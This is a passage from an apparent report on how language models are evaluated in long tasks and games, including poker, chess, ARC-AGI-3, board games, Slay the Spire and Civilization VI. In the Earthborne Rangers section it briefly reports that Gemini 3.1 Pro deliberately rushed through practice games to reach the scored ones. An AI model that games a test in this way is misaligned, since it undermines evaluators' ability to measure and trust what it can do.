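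*AutoVend* (2026) describes several successors to Vending-Bench. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several models compete, each running one machine. Other tests use a supermarket, an online store or several stores that share a warehouse. Most of these tests measure success by the money the business makes. *AutoVend* points out that it is hard to tell from the final outcome why a model succeeded or failed. One bad order in the first month and a gradual loss of attention over the year could lead to the same bank balance. Newer tests therefore also measure progress during the run or trace profits and losses to particular actions.

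Counting completed steps is another way to locate a failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses a 32-step cybersecurity exercise on a simulated company network. Later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so the number completed shows how far a model got even if it did not finish. The count does not measure how hard the steps were, and a model may get stuck on one difficult step while still pursuing the goal.

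### Keeping hold of a goal

A long run can produce more text than a model's context window can hold. If each action and its result use 500 tokens, 1,000 actions produce 500,000 tokens, about twice what a 256,000-token window can hold. The harness then has to remove some of the text, and if it deletes the oldest text first, it may start with the original instructions.

Many harnesses instead have the model summarise the run so far and continue from the summary. This saves space, but a summary can leave out a detail that becomes important later. If each new summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has only about an even chance of surviving 14 summaries. The harness can protect the goal by keeping the original instructions in every prompt, but there is no way to know in advance which other facts the model will need.

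A model can also keep notes in a file outside its context window. The notes stay the same however long the run gets, but they help only if the model records the right things and checks them at the right time. In the vending example, a list of outstanding orders would prevent the second purchase only if the model checked it before buying.

How much history to keep depends on the task. In MAKER, the model needs only the current position, so discarding everything else makes its answers more reliable. Removing earlier turns also made Sinha and colleagues' models less likely to repeat their errors. But in METR's debugging example, the model needs a record of failed repairs, because without it the model could keep trying the same ones. The safest history to discard is text that repeats facts already in the notes, provided the notes are correct. MAKER guards against errors in what it carries forward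 by voting on the new position as well as the move.

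## Choosing moves against an opponent in chess, poker and new games

The quality of a move against an opponent depends on the reply, whereas a solution to the Tower of Hanoi works whatever anyone else does. A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against a particular opposing strategy. In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's.

Chess and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player gains exactly what the other loses. Each game has a value, which is the first player's average result when both players use equilibrium strategies. A first player who uses an equilibrium strategy averages at least this result, whatever the opponent does. Any other strategy may average less against the opponent's best response, and the shortfall is called its exploitability.

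Both chess players see the whole board, so an equilibrium strategy can always choose the same move in the same position. Poker players hide their cards, and a player who always plays a given hand the same way gives information away.

### Poker with three cards

In 1950, Harold Kuhn published a tiny version of poker that shows why bluffing is necessary. The deck contains a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player bets one more chip or checks, which means passing. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can check or bet, and the first player answers a bet by calling or folding. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

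Suppose the second player holds the queen and faces a bet. The pot contains three chips and calling costs one, so calling is profitable if the first player has the jack more than a quarter of the time. The first player makes calling and folding equally good by betting the king three times as often as the jack. In one equilibrium, the first player always bets the king, bluffs with the jack a third of the time, and checks the queen but calls a later bet with it two-thirds of the time. The second player calls a bet with the queen a third of the time, bluffs with the jack a third of the time after a check, and always bets or calls with the king.

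The table gives the first player's average result in chips for each deal. In the last two columns, the first player never bluffs but otherwise plays the same way.

| First player | Second player | Equilibrium | No bluffs, same opponent | No bluffs, opponent never calls with the queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +1 | +1 | +1 |
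| Queen | King | −5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 | +4/3 | +1 |
| Average | | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/9 |

The value of the game to the first player is therefore −1/18, a small disadvantage from having to act first. A first player who never bluffs does no worse against the equilibrium opponent, because the jack loses one chip on average whether the player bets it or not. But an opponent who notices this can fold the queen to every bet, since the bet must come from a king, and the first player then loses twice as much on average. Folding every queen this way is also risky, because the first player could respond by bluffing with every jack.

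So a player can break even against perfect play and still be exploitable.

### Chess between language models

Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, and Google DeepMind launched the Game Arena in August 2025 to compare how well general-purpose models play games. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the harness is public and that the rankings come from many games between every pair of models. In chess, the models receive only text. The organisers, as quoted by Chessdom, allow "no tools, no move validation", so the models cannot consult a chess engine.

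OpenAI's o3 won the eight-model chess exhibition that opened the Arena, taking all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against Grok (Chessdom, *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*). *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings by February 2026. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, says that these models improved significantly on Gemini 2.5 and that they rely on pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of examining millions of positions. The models mention concepts such as king safety in their written reasoning, but these concepts may not have determined their moves.

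Ratings from games between models can't show how well the models would do against people. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in more than 800 games and included Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, as an opponent. No language model beat Maia, and a few did worse than a player that chose legal moves at random. Maia's rating in this contest was 2220, compared with 1948 for o3. Maia's Lichess rating is only about 1600, so the contest's ratings are not comparable with human ones.

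Liu and colleagues also tested single moves in 1,000 positions, with and without a list of the legal moves in the prompt. The table shows how often each model chose a legal move and how often it chose one of the three best moves according to Stockfish. All the models could reason in writing before choosing a move.

| Model | Legal, with list | Legal, no list | Top three, with list | Top three, no list |
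|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 32.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 25.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |

Maia chose one of the three best moves 78.3% of the time, while the random player did so 14.8% of the time. A list of legal moves prevents most illegal moves, but it didn't help o3, Gemini or GPT-4.1 find good moves. Ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain most of the gap between o3 and Maia.

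In blindfold games, the models received the moves played so far but not the position, so they had to track the board themselves. Without a list of legal moves, the share of o3's moves that were legal fell from 98.0% to 86.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's share fell from 82.5% to 44.6%.

Written reasoning helped some of the standard models much more than others. Given a move list, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose one of the three best moves 16.1% of the time when it had to answer at once and 26.7% when it could reason first. GPT-4.1 improved only from 25.0% to 25.9%.

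Specialised training made a larger difference. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chess, partly by rewarding moves that Stockfish rated highly. With a list, it then chose one of the three best moves 40.2% of the time, up from 13.4%. The training added no layers, and the grandmaster-level transformer that Ruoss and colleagues built has only 16. A lack of chess training therefore explains language models' weak play better than a lack of depth does.

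### Why chess tests disagree

The Game Arena's leaders in February 2026 were newer than any model in *ChessArena*, so their progress does not contradict the earlier models' defeats by Maia. The tests also treat illegal moves differently. If a single illegal move lost the game, a model that chose legal moves 98% of the time would get through 40 moves in 45% of games, while one that did so 85.5% of the time would get through in about 0.2%. A harness that lists the legal moves or allows another attempt prevents most of these losses.

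Models may play chess openings from memory, because every game starts from the same position and many books and websites discuss the usual first moves. *LLMs and path autonomy* describes two games between GPT-5.5 and Claude that began with the same ten moves. Liu and colleagues argue that memorised answers are hardly a concern because chess has about 10^47 possible positions. Their argument is reasonable for the middle of a game but weaker for the opening.

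Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 newly generated positions to avoid familiar openings. A program plays the first six moves for each side at random, and Stockfish then continues at a randomly chosen strength. The program keeps positions with a single best move that the weakened Stockfish missed, but leaves out obvious captures. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best frontier model solved less than 40%. Five people also attempted puzzles from the test, and two of them, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75% of a sample of 20. Because the samples were so small, their true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

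By contrast, o3 solved 55.6% of *ChessArena*'s puzzles, even though it had to find every move of each solution. Those puzzles came from a public Lichess database, so o3 may have seen some of them in training. The puzzles may also have been easier, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Token limits also differ between tests. *ChessArena* let reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens, while Epoch AI allows a million. Even a generous limit can affect the score. An audit of Epoch AI's test found that several versions of Claude often used up their tokens without giving an answer. In October 2026, Epoch AI changed the harness to ask for an immediate move when a model reaches the limit, and reran the test on every model it could. GPT-5.5 lost one of its games against Claude because it ran out of tokens and the software played random moves for it.

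### How many hands it takes to rank poker players

The Game Arena added poker in February 2026, with a knockout tournament for the top eight models in its poker rankings. They played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards and share five more that are revealed in stages. At each stage, a player can bet any number of chips up to their whole stack.

Other contests have used larger tables. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table, and GPT 5.2 earned the highest rating. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that o3 won a five-day event with nine models. Most of the models played well but had trouble with bluffing, basic arithmetic and position, the advantage of acting after an opponent. Results from these contests are harder to compare with perfect play, because an equilibrium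 strategy does not guarantee a minimum result when there are more than two players.

Luck makes any poker ranking uncertain. Suppose one player is better by 10 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand, and the standard deviation of a single hand's result is 15 big blinds. Over 1,000 hands, luck typically moves the result by about 47 big blinds per 100 hands, almost five times the better player's advantage. The advantage is twice as large as the typical effect of luck only after about 90,000 hands. Halving the advantage would quadruple the number of hands needed to reach that point.

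Provost, Ilenic and colleagues reduce this problem in their GTO Wizard Benchmark with a method called AIVAT. It estimates how much each new card helped a player, compared with the cards that could have appeared instead, and subtracts that amount from the result. The corrections average zero, so they reduce the effect of luck without favouring either player. In their tests, AIVAT needed a tenth as many hands for the same statistical confidence. That would reduce the 90,000 hands in the example to about 9,000.

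### Games that no model has seen

Models' training text includes many poker strategy guides, so even a reliable poker ranking can't separate reasoning from familiarity with the game. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a program that generates new two-player betting games. It varies the deck, the hands and the order of betting, and can add auctions, card swaps and chances to look at an opponent's cards. They kept 2,000 of 12,351 generated games, rejecting those that were badly unbalanced or too long, then selected 50 that differed widely from one another.

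One game uses eight cards, with three in each player's hand. Between two rounds of betting, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip for it. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus three for a pair of jacks and minus three for each king. The models receive the full rules and a list of legal actions.

Twelve models played 40,412 matches of one deal each. The software repeated every deal with the seats swapped, so both models had the same chances. If two ratings in the table differ by one, the stronger model finishes one chip ahead of the weaker per deal, on average.

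| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
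| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The first four are too close to rank with confidence. Models differed most in games where the best action depends heavily on what happens later in the deal. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of the games where later events matter least to the best action, and 5.0 chips in the third where they matter most. Higher stakes may account for some of the increase. The spread of ratings in the eight hardest games was 1.7 times the overall spread, but only 1.35 times after adjusting for stakes.

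Shadarevian and colleagues then calculated equilibrium strategies for 27 of the 50 games and had ten models play against those strategies. Each model played both seats, so a perfect player would break even. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (uncertainty range −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

As the three-card example shows, breaking even against an equilibrium does not prove that a strategy is safe. The researchers therefore gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium requires a random choice. None randomised correctly, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer. An opponent who knew these habits could gain about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 against the top group on average and 0.13 against the weakest. These amounts are small, but they apply only if every other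 move follows the equilibrium.

The researchers also scored individual decisions in 24 of the solved games. GPT-6 Astra chose an action as good as any available 99.1% of the time. However, these 24 games include only two of the 16 in the hardest third. Most of the unsolved games are too large to solve on one machine, so near-perfect play in small games may not extend to large ones.

A model that plays the equilibrium strategy can also miss a chance to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In one generated game with a jack, a queen and a king, the equilibrium strategy bluffs with the jack 9 times out of 13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out, but Llama called every time it held the queen, so Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against the queen. A player who mixed bluffs and strong bets correctly would win back such losses when it bet with a king and Llama called. But the best response to someone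 who always calls is never to bluff, and a model that plays only one deal against an opponent has little chance to learn that the opponent always calls.

### Knowing what the opponent will do

Another *GENSTRAT* experiment separated modelling an opponent from calculating a reply. Three language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of the games as programs. Other models then played against these programs, with or without a description of the opposing program's strategy. The description improved their results by an average of 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

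In five of these games, the researchers could calculate the best response exactly. They scored play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

| Model | Strategy hidden | Strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. The two frontier models could evidently find a nearly perfect reply when given the opponent's strategy. Their lower scores against hidden strategies don't necessarily mean they are poor at modelling opponents, since even an ideal player can't fully exploit a strategy it doesn't know.

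More thinking also seems to help, but the evidence is weaker. Shadarevian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in four model families. All four won more chips at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 per game, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain was statistically significant, and it came from three games. The content of the written reasoning may matter more than its amount. Reasoning about a model's own cards was associated with better results in games where private information mattered, and planning ahead was associated with better results in games that depended on later play. Reasoning about the opponent was not associated with better results.

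The ranking also held in other games. Predictions from the original 50 had a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means an identical order) with the results in ten new betting games. The correlation was 0.95 across six further games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation, and it remained high after the researchers accounted for general ability. The stronger models also did no better in games that resembled well-known forms of poker. Memorised solutions can't explain these results, though the paper acknowledges that models may still draw on general knowledge about betting and bluffing.

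### Playing against the clock

Long written reasoning takes time, which is a disadvantage if the game continues while the model thinks. *Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with STAR, a war game on a hexagonal grid in which each side sees only part of the map. In one version, the models take turns and can think for as long as they like. In the other, both act in real time. The table compares win rates for GLM-4.6 and two pairs of related models, each with a reasoning model and a standard one.

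| Model | Turn-based | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 100% | 21% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 23% | 73% |
| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first of 14 models in the turn-based version and 17th of 18 in real time. In the real-time version, the Qwen model that didn't reason at length averaged 492 actions per game, compared with 95 for its reasoning counterpart. The two versions had different opponents, so the change in a single model's win rate doesn't precisely measure the effect of time pressure. The reversal within each pair is better evidence, because both models faced the same change of opponents.

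The real-time results also depend on the speed of the hardware and software running the models. Li and colleagues attribute GLM-4.6's success partly to this speed, so a model that does badly in real time might play much better on a faster system.

### Writing a program that plays

A model can avoid the time problem by writing a program to choose its moves before the game starts. The program can react far faster than the model, but the model has to foresee the situations that may arise and specify what to do in each. This is closer to designing a complete strategy than to choosing a move.

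*Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues) applies this approach to poker. Models write and revise programs that play at six-player tables, and Claude 4 Sonnet's programs performed best. Such results measure programming ability as well as strategy, so they aren't directly comparable with results from models that play their own hands.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) tests the same skill in StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each of nine models has one hour to write a C++ program to play the game, starting from one that can only gather resources. During the hour, the model can run practice games, read reports on them and improve its code. Each model does this five times, and the resulting programs play against 13 others, ten of them competitive programs written by people.

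GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score in October 2026, but its programs won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written programs, or about 19 out of 270. McPheeters notes that the one-hour limit explains some of this gap.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against strong opponents. GPT-6 Astra began playing strong opponents early, while its own program was still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, winning 37% of its games overall after practising almost entirely against weaker programs. The comparison covers only nine models, and the pattern may partly arise because better models also choose better practice.

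## Steering through long and unfamiliar games

Chess and poker have fixed rules that a player can read in advance, and each game or hand ends fairly soon. In other games, a choice may pay off only hundreds of decisions later, or players may have to discover the rules by trying things out. Either way, players get little immediate feedback on whether a move was good.

### Guessing a rule and testing it

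A player who doesn't know the rules has to observe the situation, guess a rule that would explain it, test the guess by acting, and revise it if the result doesn't fit. One developer's post, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, gives a small example, a text game with ten rooms in which the player has to find three keys and unlock the last door. The hardest puzzle is a room that rotates when the player works a crank in a different room. The crank's handle is missing, so the player first has to find it in a third room and bring it to the crank. In August 2026, about four months after the developer wrote the game, Claude Opus 5 became the first model to solve it.

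In a puzzle like this, a player who turns the crank may see no change, either because the crank is broken or because it moved something out of sight. The player can find out which by checking the other rooms and the exits. Turning the crank again won't help, because nothing nearby would change in either case.

A player who chooses informative actions needs far fewer of them to work out a game's rules. Suppose eight possible rules fit everything the player has seen so far. If half of them predict one result of an action and half predict another, the action eliminates four. Three actions that each halve the remaining rules are enough to find the right one. If all eight rules predict the same result, the action eliminates none of them, however often the player repeats it.

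The process can fail at any stage. A player may overlook a clue, settle on the first rule that seems to fit, choose actions that don't test it, or forget what an earlier test showed.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline. It explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a score for completion alone would not show how efficiently the model learned to solve the game. Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. A model that tries every control in every position might finish in 400, while one that works out the rule might finish in 20. Both complete the level, but the first scores much lower. Thinking doesn't count as an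 action, so the test measures how much experience a model needs rather than how much computing power.

The best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's later rescoring. A model can also lose points by taking too many actions on levels it completes, so this score doesn't mean that it solved one level in 200. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on a second one, the Provider Adapter harness. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* gives the lower score in its headline, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives only the higher one.

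Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents, describes the second harness as one continuous conversation that keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn and compacts the text when it gets too long. Suppose a model notices that a key turned when the player stepped on a blue tile, and infers that each blue tile gives the key a quarter turn and that the door needs two more. With this reasoning kept, the model can go straight to the next blue tile. If the harness kept only the moves and resulting positions, the model would have to work out the rule again on its next move and might reach a different conclusion.

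The 37-point gap suggests that Astra lost many points on the Standard harness because it didn't retain what it had discovered, not because it couldn't discover it. But the second harness differs in other ways too, so keeping the reasoning may not account for the whole gap. According to Beam AI, the near-perfect result cost hundreds of dollars per game.

People remember their own reasoning while they play, so the higher score is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do with good memory. For comparing companies' models, ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like measure. OpenAI's results table, as Vellum reproduces it, lists 99.9% for Astra and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which is more than three times as high, but on the Standard harness Astra's score is about twice as high.

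OpenAI also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and describes this as effectively human parity. ARC Prize found too that Astra needed fewer interactions than the baseline. In another test, with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run its own code. A model with this tool could simulate a game and test plans in the simulation, without using actions in the real game.

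Harnesses already supplied memory and navigation in the first well-known public runs of a long game. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a role-playing game with many caves and mazes. The harness gave the model screenshots, data from the game's memory, a tool for walking to a chosen spot, and a file for notes. Claude still got stuck in one cave for days. A few months later, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the closely related Pokémon Blue with an independent developer's harness, which kept a map of explored areas and used separate copies of the model to plan routes. Because the harnesses differed, the difference in progress is weak evidence of which model was better at finding its way.

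### Playing the same game ten times

Besides keeping a rule in mind until the end of a game, a model may have to learn to play better from one game to the next. Epoch AI tests this by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. It chose the game partly because few people know it, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies.

In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, each run consists of ten playthroughs of the game's opening segment, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models receive the rules but have to find out which 21 objectives earn points, including completed missions, rewards and certain events. The first eight playthroughs are for practice, and the score is the better of the last two. The harness summarises older text and the model can keep notes, as in long work tasks.

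In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported very little evidence of learning. Scores stayed roughly flat over up to 30 playthroughs and were far below the 20 objectives an expert achieved. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones, but only because they started higher.

Much of the problem was fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so taking less fatigue leaves more time to pursue objectives.

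| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |

The figures match a 24-card deck that loses one card per round plus the fatigue. At 2.1 fatigue, for example, the deck lasts 24 / 3.1 = 7.7 rounds. The models often pursued an objective without first dealing with the animals and obstacles around them, and did not correct this habit with practice.

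The models also explored too little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck by choosing one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types. Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used a single type for at least half of its practice games. A player who uses the same deck eight times may get better at playing it, but can't find out whether another deck is stronger. Gemini 3.1 Pro even ended several practice games as quickly as possible to get to the ones that counted.

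To test whether the models lacked only knowledge, Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice. The models then achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives but remained well below the expert. A more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later helped more. So the models could use some lessons they had failed to learn for themselves, but at first they also had trouble applying good advice.

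The expert's result came from a single person, so Epoch AI tested 15 more people, two of whom dropped out. They used a text interface much like the models' and had up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. The best player achieved all 21 objectives. Epoch AI recruited the players from its researchers' networks, and some already knew the game, so their average does not represent ordinary beginners.

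GPT-6 Astra changed the results by achieving a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to an October update from Epoch AI. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it lets a player avoid most of the fatigue and travel that the test is supposed to measure.

Banning the card makes sense for a test of tactics, but it also removes evidence that a model can discover a powerful strategy. Earlier models had used the card without realising how powerful it was, and finding a strategy that makes the usual difficulties irrelevant is a strategic achievement. But a model that has found one such card may still be poor at everything the card lets it avoid. Epoch AI reports that, since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the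 best.

A high score doesn't prove that a model learned from practice, because it might have played just as well at the start. So Epoch AI also runs each model with only two playthroughs, both scored, and subtracts that result from its score after eight practice games. In the July tests, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. The newest models can now gain about as much from their own notes as the July models did from expert advice, although the rules of the test have also changed since July.

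How much a model learns also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the harness summarised its text after 250,000 tokens instead of waiting until the context window was almost full. With the same change, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. An outside audit by Generality Labs found that models' notes were often contradictory and full of anecdotes instead of general lessons. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it is testing.

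### Choices that pay off hundreds of decisions later

In the card game Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower and fights monsters. After most fights, the player may add a new card to the deck. A defeat ends the run, and the next run starts with a weak deck. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that a run of the sequel, Slay the Spire 2, takes about 800 decisions with one of the characters. Around 85% of these are made in combat, but the others determine which cards the player will have in every later fight.

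A card that helps now can hurt later, because each card added to the deck makes the others come up less often. Suppose the player draws five cards per turn and has one card that is essential in long fights. With a deck of 15 cards, it comes up once every three turns. If the player adds 15 attacks to get through the early fights, it comes up once every six. The final bosses have so much health that the player needs a deck whose damage keeps growing during a fight, which is often very different from a deck that does well early in the game.

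The final result is also a poor guide to which decisions were good, because luck matters so much. Chen and colleagues compared 15 versions of a specialised network from late in its training on the same 1,000 starting conditions. In 783 of them, some versions won and others lost. They also took 241 runs that the network had lost to the last two bosses and replayed those fights with new random events. The same network won both fights 41% of the time. A player who lost the first time might have concluded that the deck was bad and changed a sound strategy.

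In October 2026, Epoch AI published its first results from SpireClimb, which tests frontier models on both games. The models play through a computer-use harness, in which a model typically looks at the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard. Chen and colleagues give the best win rates from the report and the estimate that top human players win at least 80% of runs at the highest difficulty of both games.

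| Game and setting | Best language models | Top human players |
|---|---|---|
| Original game, easiest | 98% | not given |
| Original game, hardest, with the extra final boss | 20% | 80% or more |
| Sequel, hardest | 35% | 80% or more |

Epoch AI reports that frontier models could barely beat the original game a few months earlier. They now win almost every run at the easiest setting, which is good evidence that they can keep pursuing a goal through hundreds of decisions.

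The hardest setting leaves much less room for error. If a run had 50 equally risky floors, a player who wins 20% of runs would lose on about one floor in 32, and a player who wins 80% on about one in 225. In practice, the risk is concentrated at the end, where the last two bosses accounted for 47% to 68% of the specialised networks' defeats, depending on the character.

Those networks, which make up the AlphaDefect system, won 62% to 77% of runs at the sequel's highest difficulty without any search, compared with 11% to 20% for runs that people of all levels had uploaded to a community website. Each network chooses its moves without writing any reasoning and is built around a transformer with only six layers, though one character's network runs it twice. As in chess, having too few layers is therefore unlikely to explain why language models play worse.

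The specialised networks, though, trained on between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions per character, equivalent to about 1.6 to 8.4 million full runs. The game software also supplied them with calculations, such as how much damage each card would do after all bonuses and penalties. When Chen and colleagues removed these calculations late in one network's training, its win rate ended up 8.3 points lower than it would otherwise have been. A model that reads the screen has to do more of these calculations itself.

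Language models can't play millions of runs before a test, so some researchers have tried to give them better notes. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system for Slay the Spire 2 that never shows the model its full history. Before every decision, it assembles a new prompt from fixed instructions, the current situation and legal actions, relevant game rules, summaries of earlier runs, and strategic advice that fits the situation. This keeps the prompt short no matter how long the run gets.

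The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that the system won 3 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty without the stored rules, summaries and advice, and 6 of 10 with the library of advice. Luck could easily explain that difference. The highest difficulty the system reached is better evidence. It was between levels 6 and 8 when the system kept learning between runs, and between levels 2 and 4 when it didn't. In a separate assessment, frontier models had won no games of Slay the Spire 2 in any of five setups. The games and settings differ from those in SpireClimb, so the results don't show whether better notes would also help the newer models.

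### A threat that grows slowly

A strategist also has to notice changes that only become important later. In the strategy game Civilization VI, each player develops a country over several hundred turns and can win in six ways, including science, religion, diplomacy and culture. Liam Wilkinson, who builds AI systems for governments, wrote software that lets a language model play the game. His post *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) is one developer's account of a few games, so it can illustrate a type of failure but can't show how common that failure is.

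In one game, the model had a strong economy, alliances on all its borders and a diplomatic victory within reach. Meanwhile, France had been spreading its culture to every city on the map for about a hundred turns. When the model identified the danger, it could no longer find a peaceful way to stop France. On turn 305, it used nuclear weapons to destroy the French city of Toulouse. France still won, but by a different route from the one the model was trying to block.

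Wilkinson blames what he calls the "sensorium effect". A person playing the game sees the map, moving units and notifications all at once, while the model gets only what it requests through 76 tools. A general overview gives it four lines of text about its own country. It has to request a list of its units to find out that enemy soldiers are nearby, and nothing prompts it to check a rival's culture.

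Regular checks matter most for slow changes. Suppose a rival's influence grows by 1% per turn. Each turn's change is easy to ignore, but after 100 turns the influence is 2.7 times as large. A player who checks every 20 turns would see a 22% rise at the first check and still have 80 turns to respond, instead of waiting for an obvious crisis, when there may be no good moves left.

The failure may be due partly to Wilkinson's software and not only to poor attention, because he writes that the tools the model tried to use against France didn't work. In another game, however, the model had tools for tracking religion and standing instructions to use them. Playing as India, it concentrated on science while France spread its religion for 76 turns.

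A harness could report every rival's progress on each turn. That would probably prevent some of these failures, but the harness would then determine what deserves attention. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on the same game, leaves that decision to the model by design. It distinguishes available information from information the model actually brings into its context, because knowing what to check is part of the strategy.

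## Alliances, hidden roles and simulated crises

In chess and poker, players reveal their intentions only through their moves. When players can also talk, they can use messages to share facts, mislead, or commit themselves to a course of action. A commitment is only convincing if the sender would lose something by breaking it, such as a deposit or a good reputation. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when senders lose nothing by sending them and aren't bound by them. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, language models each send one short sentence before every move and are told that neither side has to do what it announced.

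### What B expects from C

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. B lies between A and C. A has one army, which can guard the border with B or seize a neutral city. Guarding the border leaves A's score unchanged. Seizing the city gains A one point if B stays at home, but A loses one point overall if B attacks the unguarded border.

B assumes that A will go for the city. B would gain one point by attacking A if C stays at home, but lose two points if C attacks. If B thinks C will attack with probability *r*, B expects to gain (1 − *r*) − 2*r* = 1 − 3*r* from attacking A, so B attacks when *r* is below one third.

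C has promised B to stay at home, but has told A that it will attack B. A's best move depends on what B thinks C will do, whatever C actually does. If B believes C's promise and puts *r* at 10%, it will see no need to defend itself and will attack A. In that case, A should guard the border even if A is certain that C will attack B.

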